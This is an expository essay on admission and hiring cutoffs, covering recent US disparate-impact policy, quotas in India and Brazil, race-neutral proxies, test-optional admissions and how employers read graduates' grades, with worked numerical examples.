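In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the order, as quoted in the Justice Department's press release on the later legal opinion, the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups' outcomes differ. K-12 Dive, an education news site, reported that the EEOC replaced its enforcement plan on June 4, 2026, with one that follows the order.

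The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for effects alone, which pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, with three changes. Tests, including SAT scores, would be presumed job-related, and an employer would have to show only that they rationally serve a valid business purpose. The plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well.

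The opinion also calls the 1978 guidelines unworkable. They list 34 "essential" items that an employer must document when using job performance data to show that a test predicts success.

The calculations in earlier sections support part of the opinion's argument. When groups' score distributions differ, nearly every selective cutoff has a disparate impact, so most useful tests would fail a rule that treated the gap as proof. *Ricci* also shows that employers sometimes respond to the threat of a lawsuit by making decisions based on race.

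Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that a gap between groups has never been enough to prove a violation. The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026), stresses that only unjustified impacts are illegal and that workers of every race and sex can sue, which the Office of Legal Counsel accepts. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, argues that the doctrine gives employers a reason to check whether their tests measure anything useful. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she describes a trucking company that rejected women based on a test it could not connect to the job, although many of them had already done the work successfully. The EEOC used disparate-impact law to win them a settlement in 2021.

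A better test doesn't always reduce the gap, though, because random test error can bring the groups' selection rates closer together. The doctrine helps most when the test penalizes a group for something the job doesn't require, as it apparently did in the trucking case.

The opinion's reading of the statute looks strained. Congress required employers to "demonstrate" business necessity, and presuming that tests are job-related removes much of that burden. Under the statute, a plaintiff who shows an impact can win without proposing an alternative if the employer cannot justify its practice, but the opinion requires plaintiffs to propose one. The opinion also has to explain *Griggs*, where the courts had found no discriminatory intent. It argues that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious anyway, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its test requirement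 on the day Title VII took effect.

The constitutional argument is stronger, because the Supreme Court has warned that liability based on statistics alone could push employers towards quotas. The opinion relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 ruling that narrowed the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Burrows answers that *Callais* concerned a deliberately race-based electoral map, while Title VII's rules are neutral. The Court has not decided whether the reasoning in *Callais* applies to employment.

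For now, the opinion binds only the executive branch. The EEOC plans two separate steps against the 1978 guidelines, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). One would rescind the guidance on how to assess and justify tests, with a final rule due in November 2026 and effective in January 2027. The other would end the duty to keep records of selection by race and sex, and must first go through public comment. In October the commission sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* described the guidelines as close to withdrawal. On the planned timetable, they stay in force until at least January 2027.

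Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the statute. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still sue, and employers would lose the accepted method for showing that a test is job-related. The law firm Seyfarth adds in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026) that the guidelines' record-keeping rules are part of the legal basis for employers to collect applicants' race and sex. Hsu reports in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (2026) that the commission has also voted two to one to stop requiring these reports. An employer that stops collecting the data can't calculate its own selection-rate ratio, but a plaintiff may still be able to estimate it.

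### Countries that require separate cutoffs

India's constitution explicitly allows special measures for disadvantaged groups. A 2006 law requires most central government universities to reserve 15 percent of places for Scheduled Castes (the groups once called untouchable), 7.5 percent for Scheduled Tribes and 27 percent for Other Backward Classes. A 2019 constitutional amendment allows up to another 10 percent to be reserved for poorer applicants outside those groups. Each category has its own ranking and therefore its own cutoff. Applicants from a reserved category who do well enough to get an open place generally take one, leaving the reserved place for someone else.

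Brazil's 2012 quota law reserves at least half of the places in each program at federal universities for students from public high schools. Half of those places go to students from low-income families. Within the reserved places, the shares for Black, mixed-race and Indigenous students must at least match those groups' shares of the state's population. Brazil's Supreme Court had unanimously upheld racial quotas a few months earlier, on the ground that equality sometimes requires treating groups in unequal circumstances differently. A 2023 revision made quota applicants compete for the open places first, much as in India.

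Both systems fix a share of the places, which does not guarantee equal selection rates. If B made up a third of the applicants and received half of the places, its selection rate would be twice A's. The cutoffs therefore depend on how many people from each group apply as well as on how they score.

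## Cutoffs that ignore group membership

American colleges may not set separate cutoffs by race, but many still want to admit more students from groups that a common cutoff leaves under-represented. One option is to prefer applicants with another trait that is more common in those groups, such as low family income. Another is to change the application requirements, usually by dropping the test. Both are less precise than separate cutoffs, so they can lower the quality of the admitted class more for the same change in who gets in.

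### What a proxy costs

Suppose that in the running example 60 percent of B's applicants and 20 percent of A's come from poor neighborhoods, and that within each group these applicants have the same distribution of types and scores as the rest. The college has 500 applicants from each group and 138 seats. It wants B's selection rate to be 0.8 times A's, which gives B 44 percent of the seats. If it could set a separate cutoff for each group, it would choose 1.14 for A and 0.80 for B. If it may use only scores and neighborhoods, its best cutoffs are 0.56 for applicants from poor neighborhoods and 1.35 for everyone else.

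| Applicants | Number | Admitted under a common cutoff of 1 | Admitted under neighborhood cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, poor neighborhood | 100 | 19 | 31 |
| A, other neighborhood | 400 | 74 | 46 |
| B, poor neighborhood | 300 | 27 | 51 |
| B, other neighborhood | 200 | 18 | 10 |

B gains 16 seats overall, but the college has to reassign many more than that. Twelve of the new places go to A applicants from poor neighborhoods, and B applicants from other neighborhoods lose 8. The proxy lowers the average type of the class from 1.23 to 1.14, more than three times the drop under separate cutoffs, which would have lowered it only to 1.20.

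The difference is even larger for the last seat the college moves. Among applicants at the neighborhood cutoffs, 68 percent of those from poor neighborhoods belong to B, as do 21 percent of those from other neighborhoods. Moving a seat to an applicant from a poor neighborhood lowers the type of the student in it by 0.67 and gives B about half a seat on average. Admitting one more student from B therefore lowers the total type of the admitted students by 1.4, compared with 0.38 under separate cutoffs.

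The loss depends heavily on how well the trait separates the groups. In each row below, group B gets 44 percent of the 138 filled seats.

| Share with the trait (B, A) | Cutoff with the trait | Cutoff without it | Average type of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% (same as separate cutoffs) | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 80%, 10% | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 60%, 20% | 0.56 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| 40%, 20% | 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.01 |

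These figures assume that neighborhood is unrelated to type within each group. If the test underestimates applicants from poor neighborhoods, a lower cutoff for them partly corrects the error and could even improve the class. Friedman and colleagues found no such underestimate for students from less advantaged high schools at Ivy-Plus colleges, but a college with a different applicant pool would need to check its own data.

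### How colleges respond to a ban

A college with no useful proxy can still raise B's share by relying less on the score. In the running example, a common cutoff of −0.84 gives a ratio of 0.8 but passes about 700 people. If the college admits 138 of them by lottery, it keeps that ratio, but the average type of the class is only 0.22.

Chan and Eyster (1999), in *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality*, model an admissions office that cares about both quality and diversity. If the office can see group membership, it picks the best-qualified candidates from each group. Otherwise, it generally chooses partly at random, which increases diversity but weakens selection within each group. They find that banning affirmative action always reduces diversity and may also lower average quality.

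With the same applicants, a ban can raise or lower the average quality of the class, depending on how hard the college tries to keep its old mix. Suppose a college would accept a loss of 0.5 in type to admit a student from B instead of one from A, and therefore chose equal selection rates before the ban. With the 60 and 20 percent proxy, its best response is a small preference, with cutoffs of about 0.87 and 1.08. B's share drops from 50 to 36 percent, and the average type rises from 1.18 to 1.22. If the college instead keeps B's share at 50 percent, the average falls to 1.04.

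### Why separate cutoffs do better

Any rule that ignores group admits some number of applicants from each group. A group-aware rule can admit the same numbers but choose the applicants in each group with the highest estimated types. Every replacement looks at least as strong as the person replaced, so the average estimated type of those admitted can't fall. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, prove a version of this for the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions. They also show that if the other data completely reveal group membership, a blind rule can exactly copy any group-aware rule.

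Some machine-learning methods use group membership to train a model but withhold it when the model makes decisions. In a simulation of hiring, women had about 5 years of experience on average and men 11, and past employers had considered only experience. Women also tended to have longer hair. When one such method tried to equalize hiring rates, it learned to favor long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the old rule would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men whom the old rule would have rejected.

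The hair-length effect also appeared with real applications. Lipton and colleagues used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's program that had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, and introduced a bias by relabeling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The blind method then changed 43 admissions to rejections, and five of those applicants were women whose other details looked typical of men. The method could not raise the selection-rate ratio above 0.776, because the remaining data predicted sex only a little better than chance. Separate cutoffs raised the ratio to about 1 and reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent.

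This theorem concerns efficiency and does not settle whether a college should treat people differently by group. It also assumes the college knows the true distributions. If the college estimates a separate cutoff for group B from a small or unrepresentative sample of B applicants, that cutoff could be badly wrong.

Using data on students at several selective colleges, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2003), in *Color Blind Affirmative Action*, estimated that color-blind preferences lose four to five times as much efficiency in the short run as color-conscious ones, somewhat more than in the example above. The loss is larger because a color-blind college shifts weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that predict race. A revised version, *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action* (2006), compares this extra loss to what colleges would lose by ignoring standardized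 test scores. Both estimates rest on students who had enrolled, so they are less informative about applicants whom the colleges rejected. Both also hold applicants' traits fixed, though in the long run people might respond to the preference, for instance by moving house.

### Preferences by neighborhood and school

Chicago's selective public high schools are a real example of a neighborhood preference. *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (Ellison and Pathak, 2021) studies a period when the district filled 30 percent of the seats by score alone and divided the rest among four tiers of neighborhoods, ranked by socioeconomic status. Students competed for the tier seats only within their own tier. The paper estimates how far scores would have fallen if the district had reached the same share of minority students by using race directly. At the two most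 selective schools, this was about a quarter of the actual fall, so roughly three-quarters of the fall was avoidable. In the example above, the avoidable share is about 70 percent.

Since the late 1990s, Texas has guaranteed places at its public universities to students near the top of their high school class, originally the top tenth. This rule would produce equal selection rates if every school taught only one group, but it would give B no benefit beyond that of using class rank if every school had the same mix of groups. Its effect on the racial mix of admitted students depends on how segregated the schools are, and a student from B who attends a mostly-A school gets no help.

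The economists Sandra Black, Jeffrey Denning and Jesse Rothstein studied the students the Texas plan moved into and out of the flagship university. Top students at schools that had rarely sent anyone there became more likely to finish college. Students just outside the top tenth at the traditional feeder schools lost places, but the researchers found no drop in their graduation rates or earnings. This affects how to read the other estimates in this section. A lower average type in one college's class makes that college worse off, but not necessarily students as a whole, since the displaced students go elsewhere.

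### California and France

California banned affirmative action at its public universities in 1996. Zachary Bleemer (2023) compared the University of California's earlier affirmative action with two later policies. He estimated that affirmative action had raised enrollment of underrepresented minority students by more than 20 percent. Guaranteeing admission to top students at each high school raised it by less than 4 percent, and holistic review, in which readers judge the whole application in context, raised it by about 7 percent at the campuses that adopted it.

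Law schools in the same system kept more of the advantage they had given Black applicants. *Law School Admissions Under the UC Affirmative Action Ban* (Yagan, 2012) uses seventeen years of applications to estimate that the ban cut the admission rate for Black applicants from 61 percent to 31 percent, after allowing for changes in who applied. The rate would have been 8 percent if the schools had held Black applicants to the standards they applied to white ones, so they apparently kept a little under half of the original advantage by other means. The difference from Bleemer's results is plausible, because a law school can read its few thousand files more closely than a large undergraduate campus can read its own.

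France is a test case for preferences based on income alone. Since 2018, its national admissions platform, Parcoursup, has required each program to make a minimum share of its offers to students with need-based scholarships. The minimum is their share of the program's applicants plus two percentage points, with a floor of 5 percent. If 10 percent of a program's applicants hold scholarships, at least 12 percent of its offers must go to them. The rule comes close to requiring equal selection rates for applicants with and without scholarships.

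Gleyo (2025), in *Quotas for scholarship recipients*, compared scholarship students with similar students without scholarships, before and after the change. Among students on the academic track, the quotas led to a small but lasting rise in the prestige of the program they entered, measured by the average exam scores of the students admitted to it. Gleyo found no robust effect on whether they went on to higher education, where they applied, or their final school exams.

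The effect is probably small because the quotas are lowest at programs that attract few scholarship applicants. Gleyo simulated the quotas on the 2016 admissions round and found that the two-point bonus nearly doubled the number of students who would change programs, so a bigger bonus might have a considerably larger effect. The number of scholarship students grew every year, which weakens the comparison because those after 2018 may differ from those before. The study measures access by income, so it can't show how well income would work as a proxy for race.

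### Taking race out of a ranking

Some colleges use an algorithm to rank applications so that staff read the most promising first. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) examines how such a ranking changes when a college removes race from the data. The top-ranked pool became less diverse, and its academic merit barely improved. The running example shows the same pattern when the college moves from equal selection rates to a common cutoff.

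The study also retrained the ranking on different random samples of the same past applications. At most 9 percent of applicants landed in the top fifth every time. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. For applicants near the cutoff, the choice of training data can therefore matter as much as the choice of policy, and a small difference in rank is a poor reason to prefer one applicant to another.

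In *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025) modeled American admissions decisions from 2012 to 2020 and found that race and testing policies have smaller effects at less selective colleges. A model of cutoffs would predict this, since a college that admits nearly everyone has few close decisions to change.

### When dropping the test helps

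Requiring a test gives a college information about applicants but keeps out students who can't take it. Garg and colleagues include both effects in the model described earlier, in which the groups have the same distribution of types and the college uses group membership in its estimates. If the college requires the test, some students in each group can't apply.

If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average type of the students the college admits from each group, because the college knows less about all of them. B's share of the seats can rise or fall, depending on each group's combined reliability, which is the share of the variance in type that the college's best estimates capture using all the available information. B's share rises if dropping the test brings the two groups' combined reliabilities proportionally closer, and falls if the test was the only thing that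 measured B well.

This changes when students face barriers to taking the test. Garg and colleagues prove that, for any given quality of information, dropping the test raises B's share of admitted students if test access in B is below a certain level. Each group also has a separate access level below which dropping the test raises the average type of the students admitted from that group.

One of their simulated cases shows how much the effects can differ. Types have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the college has seats for 20 percent of the students. The test's error has standard deviation 1 in both groups. The error in the other information, such as grades and recommendations, has standard deviation 1 in group A and about 2.2 in group B.

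| Policy | B's share of seats | Average type of those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 47% | 1.09 |
| Test required, two-thirds of B can take it | 38% | 1.02 |
| No test | 34% | 0.80 |

Here, dropping the test lowers both B's share of the class and the class's average type, even though a third of B can't apply while the test is required. Without the test, the college's information on B has a combined reliability of only 0.17, compared with 0.5 for A, so very few B applicants stand out. Dropping the test would raise B's share only if fewer than about 56 percent of B had access to it, and would raise the average type only if fewer than about 2 percent did. At levels of access in between, dropping it would raise B's share but lower the average type.

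Dropping the test can also increase diversity while hurting the strongest applicants. With full access, it lowers the chance of admission for everyone above a certain type, in both groups. Among the very strongest, it also widens the gap in admission chances between equally qualified applicants from A and B. This happens even when B gets more seats, because the college then gives more of B's seats to less qualified applicants.

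### Simulations with Texas data

To see which case is realistic, Garg and colleagues fitted the model to records of students who entered the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997, before the top-tenth plan. They used college grades after the first year as the measure of a student's type. Group A came from the more privileged half of high schools and group B from the less privileged half. Class rank was a noisier measure of type for B than for A, while the test was slightly less noisy for B.

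They then simulated 10,000 applicants, half from each group, competing for 1,000 seats. Everyone in A and 40 percent of B took the test. In one version, the 40 percent were chosen at random. In the other, students knew their own grades and decided whether the test was worth its cost, so stronger students were more likely to take it.

| Other information | Who takes the test in B | Average later grades, with test | Without test | B's share, with test | Without test |
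|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class rank | Random 40% | 3.38 | 3.33 | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| Class rank | Students who choose to | 3.42 | 3.33 | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| First-year college grades | Random 40% | 3.66 | 3.74 | 29.4% | 52.4% |
| First-year college grades | Students who choose to | 3.76 | 3.74 | 52.5% | 52.4% |

Dropping the test is clearly right in the third row, where the college has excellent information without it and the test keeps out good students at random. It is clearly wrong in the second row, where class rank provides little information and the strongest students in B take the test anyway. In the first row the college has to choose between quality and diversity, and in the last row dropping the test makes little difference.

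Most colleges choose among high school seniors, so the first two rows are more relevant. Which of them applies depends on who is missing from the applicant pool, and the evidence suggests something in between. The earlier estimate of how many college-ready students never take a test implies that about a third of qualified poor students are missing. That is fewer than if a random 60 percent were missing, but many more than if strong students knew their chances.

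The simulations are only suggestive. Nearly everyone in the Texas records had a test score, so Garg and colleagues had to invent the barrier to testing. The records also cover only students the university had selected, partly on scores and class rank. This range restriction, discussed earlier, probably makes scores and class rank look less informative than they would be among all applicants.

### Estimating type without knowing the group

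All of these results assume the college can use group membership in its estimates, which American colleges can't do for race. Garg and colleagues also simulated a college that ignores group when it estimates type, this time with invented numbers. That college generally did worst on every measure, with a weaker class, fewer students from B, and a larger gap in the chances of equally strong applicants from the two groups.

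The result is partly due to the simulation's extreme assumption that every piece of information understates B by four standard deviations of type. A college that knows the group adds the four points back. A college that doesn't know the group sees applicants who could be strong members of B or weak members of A. Someone from B with a type of 2, whose errors happen to be zero, would get an estimate of 1.1 from the group-aware college and about −0.4 from the group-blind one.

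Real gaps of this kind are surely much smaller. In the running example, where the test is fair, ignoring group barely lowers the average type. A blind college should therefore worry most about information it knows is biased, and look for ways to correct it that don't involve group. For example, it can compare the number of advanced courses a student took with the number their school offers.

### When colleges compete

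The right choice can also depend on what other colleges do. Garg and colleagues add a second, less preferred college and let students decide whether to pay for the test. If only the preferred college requires it, some good students skip it and accept a guaranteed place at the other college. Some weaker students take it because they know the second college will reject them. As a result, the preferred college can end up with the weaker class.

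In a simulation of two competing colleges, both did best by requiring the test when it was cheap. When it was expensive, both dropped it, although the preferred college would have had a stronger class if both had kept it. The less preferred college gains from dropping an expensive test whatever its rival does, and the preferred college then has to follow. Colleges that announce changes to their test requirements in quick succession may be reacting to each other as much as to new evidence about the test.

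### Returning to required tests

The University of California settled a lawsuit in 2021 by agreeing to stop considering test scores at all, even though its own task force's findings had favored the test. MIT reinstated its test requirement in 2022, saying its research showed that tests help it assess all applicants and find disadvantaged students who had no access to advanced courses.

Dartmouth followed in 2024, after a faculty study found that many less advantaged applicants were withholding scores that would have helped them. Dartmouth judges a score partly by the applicant's school, so a 1400 from a weak school can be a strong signal, but applicants withheld such scores because they compared them with the published averages. This problem is specific to optional testing, and a college could solve it by either requiring scores or ignoring them. The choice depends on how much scores add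 to the rest of the application.

The University of Texas at Austin also brought tests back in 2024. It reported that students who had submitted scores earned first-semester grades 0.86 points higher than those who had not, after adjusting for class rank and other factors. Students chose whether to submit, and those with poor scores mostly didn't, so this large difference shows that a missing score is informative, but not how much better the class would have been if everyone had submitted one.

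The best evidence for requiring tests comes from highly selective private colleges, where Friedman and colleagues found that high school grades barely separate the applicants. Their applicant pools resemble those in the class-rank rows of the Texas simulation. Most of their potential applicants also take the SAT or ACT for other reasons, so a test requirement is less of a barrier. The case for requiring tests is weaker at a college whose applicants have more varied grades and often haven't taken a test.

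Some evidence suggests that dropping a test widens the applicant pool. After Berkeley stopped requiring the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study, its graduate applications rose 19 percent compared with the 2019–2020 cycle. Applications from underrepresented minority students rose 42 percent for doctoral programs and 82 percent for academic master's programs. The pandemic overlapped with this change, so dropping the GRE may not explain the whole increase. More applicants from a group also don't guarantee that more of them are admitted. Emilio Borghesan (2022), cited by Garg and colleagues, estimated that banning the SAT would slightly increase the number of low-income students and have a negligible effect on underrepresented minorities.

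A college that drops the test gives more weight to application essays and recommendation letters. Garg and colleagues cite research that found essay content is more strongly linked to family income than SAT scores are, and other research that found weaker recommendation letters for women. Several states instead require the SAT or ACT in public high schools and pay for it, often giving it during the school day. This removes most of the barrier to taking the test and keeps the information scores provide, but a college can't do it alone.

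## What a cutoff does to hiring after college

Employers see graduates' college grades, and may also know each graduate's group, how qualifications differ between the groups and how hard it was to get into the college. An employer who uses all of this treats passing the admission cutoff as evidence of a graduate's qualifications. So a rule that gave equally qualified applicants from the two groups the same chance of admission can still leave them with different chances of a job.

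Kannan and colleagues model this second selection. Each admitted student's grade equals their type plus a random error unrelated to the test's error. The college doesn't change anyone's type. The employer knows both groups' type distributions, the cutoffs and how noisy the grades are, and hires every graduate whose expected type is at least the cost of employing them. In the running example, suppose the grade's error has a standard deviation of 0.5, like the test's, and the employer requires an expected type of at least 1.2.

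### What an employer infers from a grade

The employer can start by combining the grade with the group's average. This is Kelley's formula again, with a grade in place of a test score. The grade's reliability is 0.8, so

m = 0.2 × group mean + 0.8 × grade

Among people with a grade of 1, the average type m is 0.8 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Within each group, their types vary around m with a variance of 0.2.

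The employer also knows that the graduate passed the college's cutoff. Among people from one group with the same grade, test scores follow a bell curve around m with a variance of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, or a standard deviation of 0.67. The average score of those who pass the cutoff is higher than m by 0.67 × H(z). Here z is the cutoff's z-score on this curve, and H is the *hazard function*, the curve's height at z divided by the share above it (called λ in the earlier calculation of admitted students' average type). H rises with z, so passing raises the employer's estimate most for people who seemed unlikely to pass.

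Only part of a high score comes from type. The rest is luck, so the employer credits the graduate with 0.2/0.45, or 44 percent, of the rise. This gives

estimated type = m + 0.30 × H((cutoff − m) / 0.67)

With a common cutoff of 1 and a grade of 1, the estimate is 1.10 for a graduate from A and 1.03 for one from B. Passing the cutoff raises the B graduate's estimate slightly more, which narrows the difference from 0.10 to 0.07. If employers compete for graduates and pay them their expected type, as Kannan and colleagues suggest in the published version of their paper, the B graduate earns less for the same grade.

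Under a common cutoff, the formula depends on group and grade only through m. Two graduates therefore have the same estimate only if they have the same m. B's lower average reduces m by 0.1, and it takes 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 more on the grade to make that up. In general,

extra grade needed by B = (grade error variance / type variance) × (A's mean type − B's mean type)

The employer who requires 1.2 asks for a grade of 1.18 from A's graduates and 1.31 from B's. The gap between the two grades is the same for a more demanding employer, who sets both higher, and for an employer recruiting from a college with a different common cutoff. More accurate grades shrink the gap. If the college averaged four independent grades, each as noisy as the one here, the gap would be 0.03.

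The employer hires 10.1 percent of A's original applicants and 3.5 percent of B's, so the selection-rate ratio falls from 0.48 at admission to 0.35 after hiring. A little over half of the fall occurs because the employer sets a higher standard than the college, which would lower the ratio even if everyone needed the same grade. The extra 0.125 that B's graduates need causes the rest. An applicant of type 1.5 has an 84 percent chance of admission in either group, but the chance of being both admitted and hired is 62 percent in A and 55 percent in B.

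### Two goals for the whole pipeline

Kannan and colleagues consider two goals a college might have. The first is that employers have no reason to look at a graduate's group, because the same grade leads to the same hiring decision in both groups. The second is equal opportunity over admission and hiring together, meaning that an applicant's chance of getting through both depends on type, not group. Neither goal involves how many people from each group get jobs.

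A perfect test would achieve both if the college set one cutoff at the level its most demanding employer requires. A degree would then prove that a graduate is good enough for any of these employers, and they would all hire every graduate without looking at grades or groups. If the cutoff were lower, the most demanding employer would have to use grades to find the better graduates, and the groups' different averages would matter again.

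Even with an imperfect test, the college can achieve both goals by withholding grades and setting a high common cutoff. The employer then judges each student by the average type of the admitted students in their group. If both groups' averages meet the employer's requirement, it hires every admitted student, so a person's chance of a job equals their chance of admission.

An employer who sees no grades will hire from both groups only if the cutoff is high enough to bring the average type of admitted students from the lower-scoring group up to the employer's requirement. At a cutoff of 1, the average type is 1.29 for admitted students from A and 1.11 for those from B, so an employer who requires 1.2 would hire every graduate from A and none from B. Raising the cutoff to 1.13 lifts B's average to 1.2, and the employer hires everyone. For employers who require 1.5, the cutoff would have to be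 1.56, which admits only 8 percent of A's applicants and 3 percent of B's.

Several top business schools withhold grades, and Kannan and colleagues note that the practice seems limited to the very top programs, as the model predicts. They don't claim that the schools adopted it for fairness.

Employers also have a reason to resist, because at the cutoff of 1.13 about half of the B graduates they hire have a type below 1.2. An employer that can interview candidates or set its own test will get its own noisy measure of type, which plays the same role as a grade.

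Withholding information can also backfire when admission isn't selective enough to reassure employers. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. At the affected employers, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43 percent more afterwards. Agan and Starr think employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates. *Ban The Box?* (2022) analyzes such rules in a model where workers also decide whether to become qualified, and finds that hiding information can help or hurt either side.

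### Cutoffs aimed at one employer

Suppose the college reports grades and knows exactly what its one employer requires. The employer's estimate of a graduate rises with the cutoff the graduate had to pass, so the college can raise B's cutoff until the employer requires the same grade from both groups. Kannan and colleagues prove that such cutoffs always exist. If A's cutoff stays at 1, B's has to rise to 1.22.

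The employer no longer holds B's graduates to a higher standard because the college has already held B's applicants to one. But B's admission rate falls from 9.0 to 6.2 percent, and the share of B's applicants who get the job also falls slightly.

Equal opportunity needs the opposite adjustment. If the college sets cutoffs of 1.31 for A and 1.01 for B, the employer then requires grades of 1.01 from A and 1.31 from B. Applicants from both groups face the same two thresholds in opposite orders. Because the test and the grade are equally noisy, equally qualified applicants have the same chance of clearing both thresholds in either order.

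The table compares these policies for the employer who requires 1.2.

| Policy | College cutoff (A, B) | Grade needed for the job (A, B) | Type 1.5: chance of admission and job (A, B) | Share of all applicants hired (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cutoff | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.18, 1.31 | 62%, 55% | 10.1%, 3.5% |
| Employer ignores group | 1.00, 1.22 | 1.18, 1.18 | 62%, 52% | 10.1%, 3.3% |
| Equal chances for equal types | 1.31, 1.01 | 1.01, 1.31 | 55%, 55% | 8.9%, 3.5% |
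| Grades withheld, high common cutoff | 1.13, 1.13 | None | 77%, 77% | 15.7%, 7.3% |

In the third row, the college equalizes the groups' chances almost entirely by lowering A's. B's applicants face nearly the same two hurdles as under the common cutoff, so the policy does very little for a college that wants to improve B's prospects, not just make them equal to A's.

While grades are informative, no pair of cutoffs can both give the two groups equal chances and lead this employer to require the same grade from each. If the employer requires the same grade from both groups, their chances are equal only if the cutoffs are equal. But under equal cutoffs, the employer requires a grade 0.125 higher from B.

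Kannan and colleagues conjecture that equal opportunity is impossible even with one known employer. They prove this for strict cutoffs when the groups' types are equally spread out and the grade's error differs in size from the test's. They leave the case of equal errors open, including in the version published in 2019.

The third row of the table is a counterexample, so the conjecture is false as stated. When the errors are equally large, a suitable pair of cutoffs exists whatever the employer requires. As a group's cutoff rises, the grade the employer requires of that group falls continuously and without limit. However low the cutoff is, the required grade never exceeds a fixed ceiling. There must therefore be a pair of cutoffs at which each group's required grade equals the other group's cutoff.

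A college can also make the errors equal. If the test is more accurate than the grades, the college can add a random number to each score before applying the cutoff. If the grades are more accurate, it can base them on fewer assignments. Both methods discard information, which is a good reason not to use them.

### Why no cutoffs work for every employer

Real colleges send graduates to many employers with different requirements. Kannan and colleagues prove that such a college cannot achieve either goal, even if it gives up the other, when the test is imperfect and grades are informative. The result also covers rules that admit people with some probability, as long as a higher score never lowers that probability.

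The proof for the first goal starts by supposing that employers with every requirement in some range ignore group. Then the estimate of a student's type at each grade must be the same in both groups over a whole range of grades, and so must its slope, meaning how much the estimate rises with a slightly higher grade. The slope equals the variance of type among admitted students with that grade, divided by the variance of the grade's error, so the variance of type must also match. Repeating the argument with the slope of the slope, and so on, shows that every other feature of the two distributions must match. The admitted students from A and B would therefore need identical distributions of type.

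Cutoffs can't produce that. In the running example, there are 0.54 applicants from B for each one from A at type 1, 0.32 at type 2 and 0.20 at type 3. To cancel out this decline, the college would have to favor B by a larger factor at each higher type. But an applicant of very high type is almost certain to pass any cutoff, so the college admits nearly all of these applicants from both groups, and the imbalance at the top remains.

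The proof for equal opportunity reaches the same contradiction. Suppose that applicants of the same type have equal chances with every employer in the range, whichever group they belong to, and compare one employer with another that requires slightly more. The applicants whom only the first would hire must also be equally common in both groups at each type. Among the strongest applicants, this is possible only if the employer requires the same grade from both groups. Equal opportunity across the range would therefore mean that all these employers ignore group, which the first result rules out.

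These theorems concern exact equality, but a college might accept coming close. Kannan and colleagues leave open how close it can get. In the running example, the cutoffs of 1 and 1.22 were designed for one employer, but they also bring other employers' grade requirements for the two groups close together. An employer who requires 1.0 asks for grades of 0.82 from A and 0.80 from B, and one who requires 1.5 asks for 1.69 and 1.72. The gap grows to 0.08 for an employer who requires 2, because a very high grade is already strong evidence and the college's cutoff adds little.

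Equal opportunity fails more easily. With cutoffs of 1.31 and 1.01, an employer who requires 1.5 hires 30 percent of A's applicants of type 1.5 but 22 percent of B's. An employer who requires 1.0 hires 21 percent of A's applicants of type 1 and 27 percent of B's.

A college that is much more selective than its employers comes close to equal opportunity without special measures. At a common admission cutoff of 2, an employer who requires 1.2 still asks B graduates for a grade 0.125 higher, but the required grades are only 0.48 for A and 0.60 for B, and nearly all graduates exceed them. An applicant of type 1.5 has a 15.5 percent chance of being admitted and getting the job in A and a 15.3 percent chance in B. The problem matters most for graduates of less selective colleges who apply for demanding jobs.

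### Biased tests, unequal grades and learning in college

All these results assume that the test is fair and that the score gap reflects a difference in type. Suppose instead that both groups have a mean type of 0 and the test understates everyone in B by half a point. A cutoff of 1 then acts as a cutoff of 1.5 for B, so a B graduate has met a higher standard to get the degree. An employer who knows this requires a grade of only 0.87 from B graduates, compared with 1.18 from A graduates.

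An employer who wrongly believes that the test is fair requires 1.31 from B graduates. A B graduate of type 1.2 has a 74 percent chance of being hired by the well-informed employer and a 41 percent chance with the mistaken one. Admissions data can't reveal the mistake. Arbuzov describes the reverse case, in which a bias inflates one group's scores. That group's later performance then falls further below its scores than other people's does, and the shortfall is greater when luck affects scores more.

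Grades can also be more informative for one group than for the other. Suppose the groups have identical types and face the same cutoff of 1, but the grade's error is 0.5 in A and 1 in B. An employer who requires 1.5 asks for a grade of 1.69 from A and 2.14 from B. An employer who requires 1.2 asks for 1.18 from A and only 1.03 from B, because the average admitted student already meets the requirement and a mediocre grade lowers the employer's estimate less when grades are noisy. Noisy grades therefore hurt B's graduates when they apply for jobs that require someone better than a typical graduate. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* puts such differences in how much an evaluation reveals at the center of its account of discrimination.

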